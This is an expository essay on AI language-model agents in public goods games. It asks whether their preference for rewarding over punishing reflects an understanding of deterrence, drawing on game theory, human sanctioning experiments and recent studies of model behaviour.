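# Reward and punishment in norm enforcement by AI agents, and whether the choice reflects an understanding of deterrence

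## Social dilemmas, sanctions and the question about AI agents

Norm enforcement means holding the members of a group to a shared rule by rewarding those who keep it or punishing those who break it. Economists and psychologists have long studied it in people using small games played for real money, and researchers now run the same games with AI agents. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the most cooperative language models contributed about as much as people had in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. But the models reached that level mostly by rewarding one another, whereas the people had mostly used punishment. This difference led the researchers to question whether such models "understand deterrence or merely optimize for positive interactions", and whether their cooperation would last. Most of the newer models tested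 in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) paid to punish at least once, but two never did.

### What a language-model agent does in a game

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. As an agent in a game, it receives a written prompt and returns a written answer. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the prompt contains the rules, the agent's own recent moves and earnings, the reasons it gave for those moves, and an anonymous record of what the other agents did and earned. It ends by asking for a short justification and a decision. Software reads the decision, calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt. The agent's only memory of the game is the text in its prompt. The researchers gave the agents no goal, such as earning as much as they could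 or helping the group. They also reshuffled the agents' labels every round, which prevented any agent from singling out another for its behavior in earlier rounds.

The justification needs some caution because it is also output from the same model. An agent may write that it rewarded someone "to encourage cooperation" simply because such explanations usually accompany those moves in its training text.

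Developers train a reasoning model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. In early 2025 reasoning models were separate products, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could compare them as a group with "traditional" models, and the reasoning models cooperated less. But later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now get this training. Some models have a thinking mode that can be switched on or off, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them both ways in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. This isolates the effect of reasoning on behaviour better than comparing two different models, which also differ in many other ways.

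### The public goods game

Each of $n$ players receives an endowment $e_i$ and decides how much of it, $c_i$, to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor $r$ and divides it equally among all players, whatever each one paid. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) gives the payoff in its general form:

$$\pi_i = e_i - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < r < n$$

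The condition on $r$ makes this a social dilemma, a situation in which individual and collective interests conflict. Each token contributed returns $r/n$ to the contributor, which is less than one token, and $r$ to the group as a whole, which is more than one.

Take four players with 20 tokens each and $r = 1.6$. Every token in the pot then pays 0.4 to each player. If each player either pays in everything or keeps everything, the payoffs are these:

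| Players who pay in 20 | Payoff of each who pays | Payoff of each who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Whatever the other three players do, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping the endowment than by paying it in (44 against 32, 36 against 24, and so on down the table). If all four keep their endowments, each finishes with 20 tokens, whereas each would finish with 32 if all four paid in. The outcome in which nobody pays in is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

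A free rider is a player who takes a share of the pot while contributing little or nothing. The cutoff for "little" is a convention, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set at a quarter of the endowment.

### Sanctions and who pays for them

Many versions of the game add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can respond with sanctions, which are rewards or punishments. A sanction is costly if the player imposing it gives up some of their own payoff to raise or lower another player's.

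If three of the four players pay in and one keeps everything, the contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. At the rate that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, one token spent on punishment removes three from its target. If each contributor spends two tokens, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 that paying in would have brought. The contributors end with 22 each, so within that round they have only made themselves poorer. The expense makes sense as an investment if the free rider pays in next time, because each contributor then earns 32 instead of 24.

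Punishment can come from an authority as well as from peers. In *When Transparency Backfires*, a leader can deduct tokens from other members. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reserves the term "costly peer punishment" for cases where an agent voluntarily bears a cost to reduce another agent's payoff. Agents that deliberated over rules for their own societies never proposed this kind of punishment in 30 runs, although they did propose penalties for the simulation or an overseer to administer. An overseer's fine can also deter, so the result is better evidence of who the agents would have administer punishment than of whether they see any use in it.

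Peer punishment has its own free-rider problem. In the example, one contributor could leave the punishing to the other two, who would each have to spend three tokens for the same effect. They would end the round with 21 tokens and the abstainer with 24, and all three would benefit from the better behaviour that followed. This is second-order free riding, which means enjoying the cooperation that sanctions produce while leaving others to pay for the sanctions. Price and colleagues (2002), writing in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, called punishment itself a public good and added that the problem reappears at each new level. One proposed solution is to sanction those who fail to sanction, but somebody has to pay for that too. The full title of *Cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests that rewards may work better than punishments at this second level.

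An agent that never punishes might therefore be a shrewd second-order free rider, but that explanation fits badly with agents that pay for rewards. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a reward token cost its giver the same as a punishment token, so the rewarding models did not save money by choosing rewards over punishment.

### Deterrence and its neighbours

Deterrence is preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they gain from it. In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping the whole endowment, so the expected loss must be greater than 12 tokens to deter this. A punishment can deter only people who learn about it, but these may include bystanders as well as its target.

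The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, substantially revised March 2026) lists deterrence, incapacitation and reform as ways punishment might reduce crime. Incapacitation removes the ability to offend. Taking tokens from a free rider does not incapacitate them, because they need no wealth to keep their endowment instead of contributing it, but expelling them from the group would. Reform changes what the offender is inclined to do, even when nobody threatens a penalty.

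Retribution is punishing someone because a wrong deserves it, whatever the effect on later behaviour. A person who punishes on those grounds has no reason to stop when punishment no longer affects behaviour.

Rewarding good behaviour differs from deterrence, but the two overlap. A player who hands tokens to everybody gives nobody a reason to contribute. A contingent reward does give a reason, because players who don't cooperate miss out on it. If contributors could count on more than 12 tokens in rewards and free riders on none, free riding would earn less than contributing, just as it does under punishment. A preference for rewards is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't understand deterrence. Whom the agent rewards matters much more, as does whether the rewards depend on what they can still achieve.

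Deterrence and retribution are hard to separate in practice because an ordinary punishment serves both. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated them with a trust game. Players could hand money to a trustee, the experimenters multiplied it, and the trustee returned half of it, a quarter or nothing. One player could then pay to cut the trustee's earnings. The trustee would learn about the punishment in the open condition but never in the hidden one, so the punisher knew that a hidden punishment could not teach the trustee anything.

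The 111 men in the punisher's role still paid for hidden punishment when trustees returned nothing, but they punished more often and more heavily when punishment was open. To control for spite and dislike of unequal payoffs, Crockett and colleagues also ran games in which a computer set the return, and the men spent less on hidden punishment in those games. The experiment therefore showed that the men were motivated by both retribution and deterrence, without relying on what they said about their motives.

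The men's own account of their motives would have been misleading. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated retribution low as a motive, at 1.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Their deterrence ratings correlated with the extra money they had spent on open punishment, but their retribution ratings did not correlate with their retributive punishment. If people report some of their motives less reliably than others, a language model's brief justification is not strong evidence of its motives by itself.

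### Rival explanations for the same behaviour

An agent that rewards contributors and does not punish free riders may be trying to change how the others act later. It may also be avoiding harm to others, applying a rule of fairness, or repeating a pattern from its training text. A low punish-to-reward ratio (the number of punishments divided by the number of rewards) is compatible with any of these explanations, and more than one may be true.

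There is decent independent evidence for harm avoidance. Li and colleagues compared the survey answers of 18 models with those of people and found 17 of the models more averse to harm than the human baseline. The difference was modest and seems to come mainly from post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model towards answers that people find helpful and harmless. In one family of models, tuning increased the overall bias towards kinder answers at four of five sizes. Instructions to play a malicious person did not push harm aversion below the human level in any of the three models tested. Switching on reasoning reduced the overall bias but did not remove it. These findings concern survey answers, though, not decisions about whether to spend a token on punishment.

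*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on how well they predicted some 10,000 decisions by people in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, but the post-trained models did better in one-shot games, where there is no history to react to. The researchers suggest that post-training favours the cooperative and fair conduct people approve of, whereas people in long interactions also bluff and retaliate. The study did not test how the models themselves play, and a model that predicts retaliation poorly might still retaliate. The result also cannot separate harm avoidance from fairness, since post-training encourages both.

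A fairness rule would look different in a game where harm and fairness conflict. The usual example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and hurts the proposer. According to the literature review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several experiments have found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless they are told to maximise. If the game has only one round, rejection can't improve that proposer's later offers, because there are none. In a public goods game, the same rule could lead an agent to pay high contributors and fine low ones in the last round as much as in the first.

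The explanation from training text is harder to establish. The 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies. Researchers showed the studies' instructions to six leading models and asked what each experiment was for. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. Most of the models failed to identify it in only 10.5% of the studies of public goods and common resources. A model that recognises the game may give the answer that usually follows it in published text.

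The name given to a sanction can also affect how agents behave. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested the same costly sanction under four names: deduction, fee, points and punishment. Contributions differed between the names although the incentives did not, so the agents were responding at least partly to the word. "Punishment" drew the highest contributions at some model sizes.

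Still, simple recitation would predict the wrong result here. Peer punishment is the standard way to sustain cooperation in the experimental literature on these games, so a model that merely repeated that literature should punish. A model that rewards could be repeating other text, perhaps advice on praise and encouragement, but then we would need to know which text and why it influences the model more than the experimental literature does.

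### A working sense of "understanding"

Crockett and colleagues inferred people's motives for punishing by changing one condition that matters for deterrence and observing whether punishment changed too. We can apply the same standard to AI agents. An agent understands deterrence to the extent that its sanctions change in the right way when the conditions for deterrence change. For instance, it should spend less on a sanction that the target will never discover. It need not stop such sanctions entirely, so the size of the change matters. The men in the trust game still punished in secret, and that is not enough to conclude that they failed to understand deterrence.

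By this standard, an agent that never punishes could still understand deterrence, if it gave and withheld rewards according to what they could achieve. Punishing every free rider in every round would not by itself show that an agent understands deterrence.

Some would require more than a behavioural standard. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues caution that their agents' behaviour does not reflect "genuine social awareness" and is not evidence of intent or moral reasoning. If understanding requires awareness, a record of moves in a game cannot establish it. For the narrower question of whether cooperation lasts, the behavioural standard seems more useful, because a free rider's incentives depend on whether others sanction free riding when it would otherwise be advantageous, not on the inner life of whoever imposes the sanction.

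A weakness of the behavioural standard is that a model that has read about hidden punishment could respond correctly to a hidden-punishment experiment because it recognises the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* illustrates this weakness with Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Correct responses are stronger evidence that an agent understands deterrence when the setting is unfamiliar, and when several conditions are varied separately and the agent's sanctions change with each one.

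## What game theory says about rewards, punishments and threats

### The deterrence condition

To test whether an agent's sanctions follow the conditions for deterrence, we need to know what those conditions are. Economists usually start with the person who is thinking of breaking a rule. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay dating from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. Offenders in this account have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits from other people. Let $g$ be the gain from an offence, $f$ the size of the punishment and $p$ the probability that the offender receives it. If people care only about the average outcome, punishment deters them when

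$$p \times f > g$$

Deterrence depends on the potential offender's own estimates of $p$ and $f$. A hidden punishment, like those in the trust game run by Crockett and colleagues, can't change those estimates.

Doubling $p$ or $f$ raises the left-hand side by the same amount, but Becker showed that people who dislike risk react more to a heavier punishment, while people who enjoy risk react more to a more likely one. He also pointed out that catching offenders requires spending on police and courts, so if offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching few of them and punishing those few heavily. Players in a public goods game can't save anything this way, because they see every contribution for free and each extra token of punishment costs as much as the one before.

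### Punishing one free rider

This example uses the numbers from the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Seven players receive 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. Each player also gets 20 separate tokens to spend on sanctions or keep. A punishment token removes three tokens from its target, as before, and a reward token adds one.

A token in the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who contributed it. Keeping it is worth about 0.77 more, so a player who withholds all 20 gains about 15.4 tokens, whatever the others do. Each punishment token removes three tokens, so five are just too few to cancel that gain, and six are enough if the free rider is sure of being punished. If the free rider thinks there is only an even chance of punishment, it takes eleven. For smaller offences, a single punishment token outweighs the gain from withholding up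 to three tokens.

Suppose the other six players each spend one token to punish the free rider. The free rider loses 18 tokens and the punishers lose six between them, so the group loses 24. If the free rider then starts contributing 20 tokens a round, the pot turns them into 32 and the group gains 12 each round. The group recovers its loss after two rounds and is ahead after the third. Punishing in the last round gains nothing because no rounds remain, but punishing in the first of 15 rounds could gain the group 168 tokens for the 24 it destroys. This assumes, optimistically, that one punishment is enough to reform the free rider for good.

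The punishers recover their losses faster than the group does. Each spends one token and gets back about 4.6 a round from the restored contribution. An agent that counts only its own tokens would therefore find punishment worthwhile with a single round left to play, whereas an agent that also counts the free rider's losses would want at least three. A contributor who spent all six tokens alone would need two rounds to get them back.

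### Credible threats

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) used "threat" to mean declaring that you will do something you would plainly rather not do when the time comes. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot, that is a threat, and the trespasser may doubt that she would. Schelling argued that people can make a threat believable through commitment, by arranging things so that backing down is impossible or humiliating. They can also hand the decision to somebody who will want to go through with it, and one of his examples is giving sadists the authority to punish.

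In the public goods game, players who care only about their own tokens can't credibly threaten to punish. Punishing in the last round costs tokens and improves nothing, so nobody will do it. Everyone can work this out in advance, so all seven will free ride in that round whatever happened before. A punishment in the second-to-last round therefore can't improve the last one, so nobody will punish then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The sums above showed that punishing early pays if the free rider reforms, but a free rider who has followed this reasoning would not reform, because one punishment would not mean more were coming.

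A taste for retribution avoids this problem. The men who paid for hidden punishment in the trust game could make credible threats, because they would punish even when it did them no good. An agent that punished only to deter would be easier to exploit near the end of a game. So some punishment in the last round does not show that an agent fails to understand deterrence, but an agent that punishes just as much in the last round as in the first is probably not punishing to deter.

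Schelling noted that a threat may also need a promise. If people expect to suffer whether or not they comply, they have no reason to comply. In the seven-player game, antisocial punishment, which falls on those who contribute, could remove the incentive to contribute with a single token. A contributor who expects to lose three tokens anyway would lose only 15 more by free riding, which is less than the 15.4 gained.

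He also explained why a threat should be no bigger than it has to be. In his example, disobeying brings the other player 1 if no punishment follows and costs them $X$ if it does, while obeying brings 0. The threatener commits to punishing with probability $\pi$. The threat works if

$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+X}$$

This is Becker's condition again, since punishment takes away a total of $1+X$ and the gain is 1. A larger $\pi$ adds nothing if the threat works. If the threat fails, perhaps because the other player misheard or has unusual preferences, a larger $\pi$ makes it more likely that the threatener will have to do something that hurts both of them. By this logic, a contributor should aim for six tokens of punishment on a full free rider, not 20.

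Preventing someone from starting is also easier than making them stop. A driver can deter others from using a road by parking across it, which leaves them to decide whether to collide. To force a parked car to move, Schelling argued, one often has to start the punishment and continue until the other side gives in. Punishing a player who already free rides is harder for the same reason. Where players can't send messages, as in the experiment these numbers come from, they can show that they are willing to punish only by punishing. An agent trying to deter free riding would then have good reason to punish the first instance it sees.

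### Repeated play

The backward reasoning from the last round works only if everyone knows which round is last. Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability $\delta$, the continuation probability. Players can then punish one another without spending tokens, by no longer contributing.

The harshest version is grim trigger: contribute until anybody withholds, and then never contribute again. If all seven players follow this rule, a free rider gains 15.4 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round, since everyone's payoff falls from 32 to 20. The expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so the threat works when

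$$12 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 15.4$$

which means a continuation probability of at least 0.56. That is not very demanding, because a game with this continuation probability lasts only 2.3 rounds on average. Below 0.56, there is too little future for grim trigger to hold hostage. The threat is credible because once everybody else has stopped contributing, a player who cares about tokens will want to stop as well.

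Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. A player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move, so a free rider can win back cooperation by resuming it. The rule suits two players because each retaliation hits the player who provoked it, although a mistake can leave them retaliating in turn for a long time. In a larger group, withholding contributions also hurts innocent players, which is largely why sanctions that can be aimed at one player are useful there. In a group of seven, a contributor who withholds 20 tokens in protest takes 4.6 each from the free rider and five innocent players, some of whom may retaliate in turn. At least four of the six contributors would have to do this to take more from the free rider than the 15.4 gained by free riding.

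*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of the general result, known as the folk theorem, in which players' threats must be credible. If players care enough about the future, an endlessly repeated game can settle on any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. Full contribution is one of many such outcomes, and nobody contributing is still an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that threats can sustain cooperation among patient players, but it doesn't show that cooperation will occur.

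Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that in long games that do end, a small doubt about what the other players want can support almost the same range of outcomes. This helps with the problem of the last round. If a free rider thinks a player might punish on principle, seeing that player punish once makes this seem more likely, so even a selfish player may punish early on to earn that reputation.

### What rewards have to do

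Rewards can also satisfy the deterrence condition if a free rider misses out on enough of them. In the seven-player game, a contributor has to receive at least 16 tokens more in rewards than a free rider would. If the other six players each give a contributor one or two tokens and a free rider none, the difference is at most 12, which is too small. Three tokens from each player would raise it to 18, which is enough. If they reward free riders as much as contributors, the difference is zero.

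If all seven players contribute and reward each other equally, each gives away 18 tokens, receives 18, and ends the round with 52, counting the sanctioning tokens. Each would have had the same total without any rewards, so mutual rewards at this rate are useful only if players would actually withhold them from a free rider.

Rewards also create a bigger second-order problem than punishment does. A player who contributes but gives no rewards saves 18 tokens a round, which is more than the original temptation of 15.4. A contributor who leaves punishment to others saves about one token when there is one free rider and nothing when there is none. The group could refuse rewards to players who fail to give them. But if the experimenter reshuffles the labels every round, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, players learn who gave nothing just before the labels change and can't identify those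 players in the next round.

### Who pays, and when

Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, showed that rewards and punishments look alike to the recipient but very different to the supplier. For the recipient, a reward for cooperating and a penalty for not cooperating add together, and their sum must exceed the net loss from cooperating. The supplier provides rewards to those who cooperate and imposes punishments on those who don't. If $k$ of $n$ people cooperate and each incentive is worth $M$, rewards total $Mk$ and punishments total $M(n-k)$. Rewards therefore have the smaller total when fewer than half cooperate, and punishments do when more than half cooperate.

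In the seven-player game, a punishment token has three times the effect of a reward token, so punishment becomes the better option much sooner. The figures below are based on 16 reward tokens for each contributor or six punishment tokens for each free rider.

| Players who contribute | Tokens spent on rewards | Tokens spent on punishments | Group loss from punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 168 |
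| 1 | 16 | 36 | 144 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 | 64 | 18 | 72 |
| 6 | 96 | 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 112 | 0 | 0 |

Punishment takes fewer tokens than rewards once two players contribute. At full cooperation it takes none, while rewards take 112 tokens in every round that cooperation lasts. Schelling made the same point about promises and threats: someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Rewards do better in the last column, though, because they move tokens from one player to another without any loss to the group, whereas every punishment destroys wealth.

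Oliver expected groups to rely on punishment where nearly everybody has to cooperate, as in a strike, and on rewards where a few large contributions are enough, as in a charity drive. The public goods game resembles a strike in that the group does best when everyone contributes. But each contributor adds the same amount to the pot, so partial cooperation still benefits the group.

She also gave reasons why someone who understands all this might still punish sparingly. People often react to punishment with anger, come to resent benefiting those who punished them, and may retaliate, which leaves the punisher worse off. Enforcement can also come in cycles. When cooperation is high, punishing the few remaining offenders isn't worthwhile, so enforcers relax until enough people defect to make it worthwhile again. And when almost everyone in a group receives a reward, being left out feels like a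 punishment. An agent that rewards six contributors and deliberately skips the free rider may therefore be close to punishing, even though its tokens are labeled as rewards.

A low punish-to-reward ratio is hard to interpret. Everyone in one group might contribute because they know that free riding would cost them 18 tokens, while everyone in another contributes out of habit and nobody would punish a free rider. The ratio is zero in both groups, and they would behave differently only if someone started to free ride. The number of punishments per act of free riding is a better measure, but it can't be calculated when nobody free rides, so researchers would have to introduce a free rider to tell the groups apart.

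### When rewarders and punishers evolve together

Evolutionary models don't require players to reason about threats. Players imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population with four strategies for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Punishers cooperate and pay to fine defectors, and rewarders cooperate and pay to reward other cooperators.

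In their model of a large, well-mixed population, Oliver's asymmetry appears directly in the payoffs. If $y$ is the share of defectors, $\Pi_C$ the payoff of a plain cooperator, and $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_R$ the costs of punishing and rewarding, then punishers and rewarders earn

$$\Pi_{SP} = \Pi_C - \epsilon_P\,y, \qquad \Pi_{SR} = \Pi_C - \epsilon_R\,(1-y)$$

As defectors disappear, punishers earn as much as plain cooperators, while rewarders fall furthest behind. This helps punishers survive. But once defectors are gone, punishers have no advantage over cooperators who would never punish, so chance can replace punishers with these cooperators without anybody noticing until defectors return.

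Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each interacting with four neighbours. Punishment was better at sustaining cooperation, and reward was better for total welfare. Defectors survived in every outcome. When a sanction's cost was 0.6, cooperation fell to almost nothing if its effect was 0.4 or 1, and remained noticeable only if its effect was 3. Rewards and punishments had the same cost and effect in these simulations, so punishment's advantage did not come from a higher ratio of effect to cost like the one in the seven-player game.

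They then added an outside institution with money to spend. Paying plain cooperators increased cooperation little or not at all, but paying the punishers helped, which fits the idea that enforcement is itself a public good that people undersupply. Penalising punishers nearly eliminated cooperation.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) found that rewards produced more coordination than punishments at every budget tested. Its game is quite different from those in which punishment works better. Two firms gain by adopting different technologies, and they can sign an agreement beforehand or stay out of it. A firm can avoid the penalty for breaking the agreement by never signing, whereas a reward for keeping it gives the firm a reason to sign. An outside institution also pays for the incentives, so the players don't bear the continuing cost that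 makes rewards hard to sustain among peers. The model fixes the budget per player, and a population that always complied would use the whole reward budget but none of the punishment budget.

Reward and punishment may work best together. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) cites a model of third-party intervention in which combining them produced cooperation faster and more robustly than using either alone. These models suggest that unconditional generosity is a poor defence against free riders among peers who must give up some of their own payoff to sanction others, but none of them supports the view that an agent must punish to keep cooperation going.

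### Predictions

The rival explanations are harm aversion, a rule of fairness and a pattern copied from training text. If an agent uses sanctions to deter instead, we should expect the following:

- It punishes low contributors, or rewards only high contributors, by enough to outweigh the gain from withholding. A harm-averse agent avoids punishing and has little reason to deny rewards to free riders. A fairness rule picks much the same targets as deterrence does, so the choice of target can't separate those two.
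- It spends less on a sanction that neither the target nor anyone else will find out about. Harm aversion and fairness give it no reason to distinguish between hidden and open sanctions.
- It spends less as the continuation probability falls or a known last round approaches, and this applies to rewards as well as punishments. A fair-minded agent goes on sanctioning to the end. A harm-averse one goes on being generous to the end.
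- It adjusts to the size of the temptation. If the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 3.5, withholding 20 tokens gains only 10, and four punishment tokens are enough instead of six. A fairness rule that looks at how much somebody failed to contribute would prescribe the same penalty in both games.
- It responds to what sanctions cost and what they do. If punishment removed one token and reward added three, it should move from punishing towards rewarding. Harm aversion pushes the other way, since it should make an agent more reluctant to punish the more each token hurts.
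- It changes course when sanctions don't work. Schelling mentions burglars who steal for fun and whom no threat will reach. Against a player like that, an agent should eventually stop punishing or try something else, unless it wants to make an example for others to see. Retribution predicts no such change.
- It yields to threats that meet the deterrence condition and not to ones that don't. In the seven-player game, an agent that would otherwise free ride and cares about its tokens should contribute when it expects to lose 18 for withholding and carry on when it expects to lose three. It should also discount threats that the other player would have no reason to carry out. Fair-minded and harm-averse agents may contribute with or without a threat, so testing them this way reveals little.
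- It behaves the same when the researcher renames the sanctions or tells a different cover story with the same payoffs. A copied pattern should change with the words and may stay put when only the numbers change.

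## How people use rewards and punishments in experiments

In experiments, people sanction others only partly for deterrence. This matters because researchers often judge AI agents' sanctions by comparing them with people's.

### What changes when players can punish

Cooperation in the public goods game usually decays without sanctions. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which players contributed 40 to 60% of their endowments at first, but 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether players could stop this decay by punishing one another.

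In the experiment, 112 students played in groups of four for real money. The pot paid out as in the earlier four-player example, in which a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled others every round. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point to a player cost one token, and assigning ten cost 30. The instructions used the word "points" and avoided the word "punishment".

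If everyone cared only about money and reasoned backwards from the last round, nobody would punish and the option would change nothing. In fact it changed a great deal:

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

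Students who started without the option to punish contributed more as soon as they got it, before anyone had used it. In the fixed groups, they contributed more than in their first round, so this wasn't just the effect of a fresh start. They seem to have expected free riders to be punished. Actual punishment also had an effect. In the fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than their full endowment contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases.

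In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups were earning more with punishment by the fourth round and about 20% more in the last, but the reshuffled groups took nine rounds to earn more with it.

The punishments were also heavier than deterrence required. Players in fixed groups who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. If three players had contributed everything and the fourth nothing, 6.8 points would have cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14. Three points would have cut them to about 31, already less than the 32 the player would have earned by contributing. Each punisher may not have wanted to go so far, since three people who can't coordinate may each punish moderately and together overshoot.

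### Moving to a group with sanctions

Fehr and Gächter imposed the punishment option on their players, whereas people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach could choose whether to have it. Gürerk's doctoral dissertation, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), describes how 84 people decided at the start of each of 30 rounds whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. Rewards and punishments had the same costs and effects that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later used with language models.

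Only 36.9% of participants chose the sanctioning community in the first round, and they earned less than those in the community without sanctions, partly because they punished so much. But in the last round, 92.9% chose it and contributed an average of 19.4 out of 20 tokens. The few who stayed in the other community contributed nothing. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free riders in the other, so even someone who cared only about money had a reason to move.

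Cooperation in the sanctioning community started with the roughly 13% of participants who joined it immediately, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors. People who moved there later could have contributed and left the punishing to others, but 62.9% of them punished as soon as they arrived. Gürerk attributes this to conformity with what others in the community were doing. As cooperation spread, punishing reduced earnings less. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't.

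People in this experiment used about five punishment tokens for every three reward tokens. This ratio of 1.66 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.60, because it comes from only seven groups. Each punishment token a player received was associated with a rise of 0.44 tokens in that player's next contribution, while rewards had no reliable effect. Gürerk suggests that people may have taken a reward as a sign that they had given more than others expected and could give less.

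Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. At five of the laboratories, a large majority ended up in the sanctioning community, where people contributed and earned more, and the results met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw showed the same pattern more weakly, and in Oxford only 63.9% chose sanctions in the last round. The early reluctance to choose sanctions mostly failed to replicate, since between 53% and 69% of participants at each laboratory chose them in the first round.

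The sanctioning community allowed both rewards and punishments, so neither the original experiment nor the replication shows which of them people needed. A further experiment in Gürerk's dissertation separated them. A community with punishment alone did as well as one with both. In a community with rewards alone, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels. Contributors there mostly rewarded other contributors, which did little to change the free riders' behavior.

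### When rewards sustain cooperation

Rewards have worked better in other experiments. Social and behavioral scientists had disagreed about how well each incentive works, so Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*. Differences in what a reward was worth and whether players could recognise one another explain much of the disagreement.

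Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, used a two-person game in which a proposer divided $2.40 with a responder. Depending on the version, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, pay to lower them, do either, or do neither. Rewards alone did little to increase cooperation by proposers and punishments alone did somewhat more, but the two together increased it dramatically. How much responders wanted to reward also depended on whether they could punish. No pair played together twice, so responders couldn't gain by changing a proposer's later behavior, yet many of them paid both to reward and to punish.

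In Sefton, Shupp and Walker's public goods experiment (*The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, 2007), a reward only moved money from one player to another, whereas a punishment cost both players money. The experimenters reshuffled players' labels every round, and players rewarded one another less as the game went on. We would expect this decline if people reward partly to get something back, because changing the labels keeps players from returning a reward to the giver or penalizing someone who withheld one.

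Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, changed both conditions. Their 192 participants played in groups of four for 50 rounds, kept the same labels throughout and didn't know when the game would end. A reward cost its giver four tokens and gave its recipient 12, while a punishment cost its giver four and took 12 from its recipient. Some groups could only reward, some could only punish, some could do both, and control groups could do neither.

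Contributions to the pot declined in the control groups and stayed high in all the others. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishments did, and players earned much more with them. The lowest-earning group with rewards alone earned more than the highest-earning group with punishments alone. Part of this difference comes from the game's rules, because two players who reward each other both gain eight tokens whatever they contribute to the pot.

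In groups that could both reward and punish, people rewarded more and punished less over time. Groups that were more likely to reward players who contributed at least the average had higher contributions, while a group's readiness to punish low contributors had no detectable link to contributions. These correlations come from only ten groups, but the link with rewards remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions. This makes it less likely that the link arose because some groups were more cooperative from the start.

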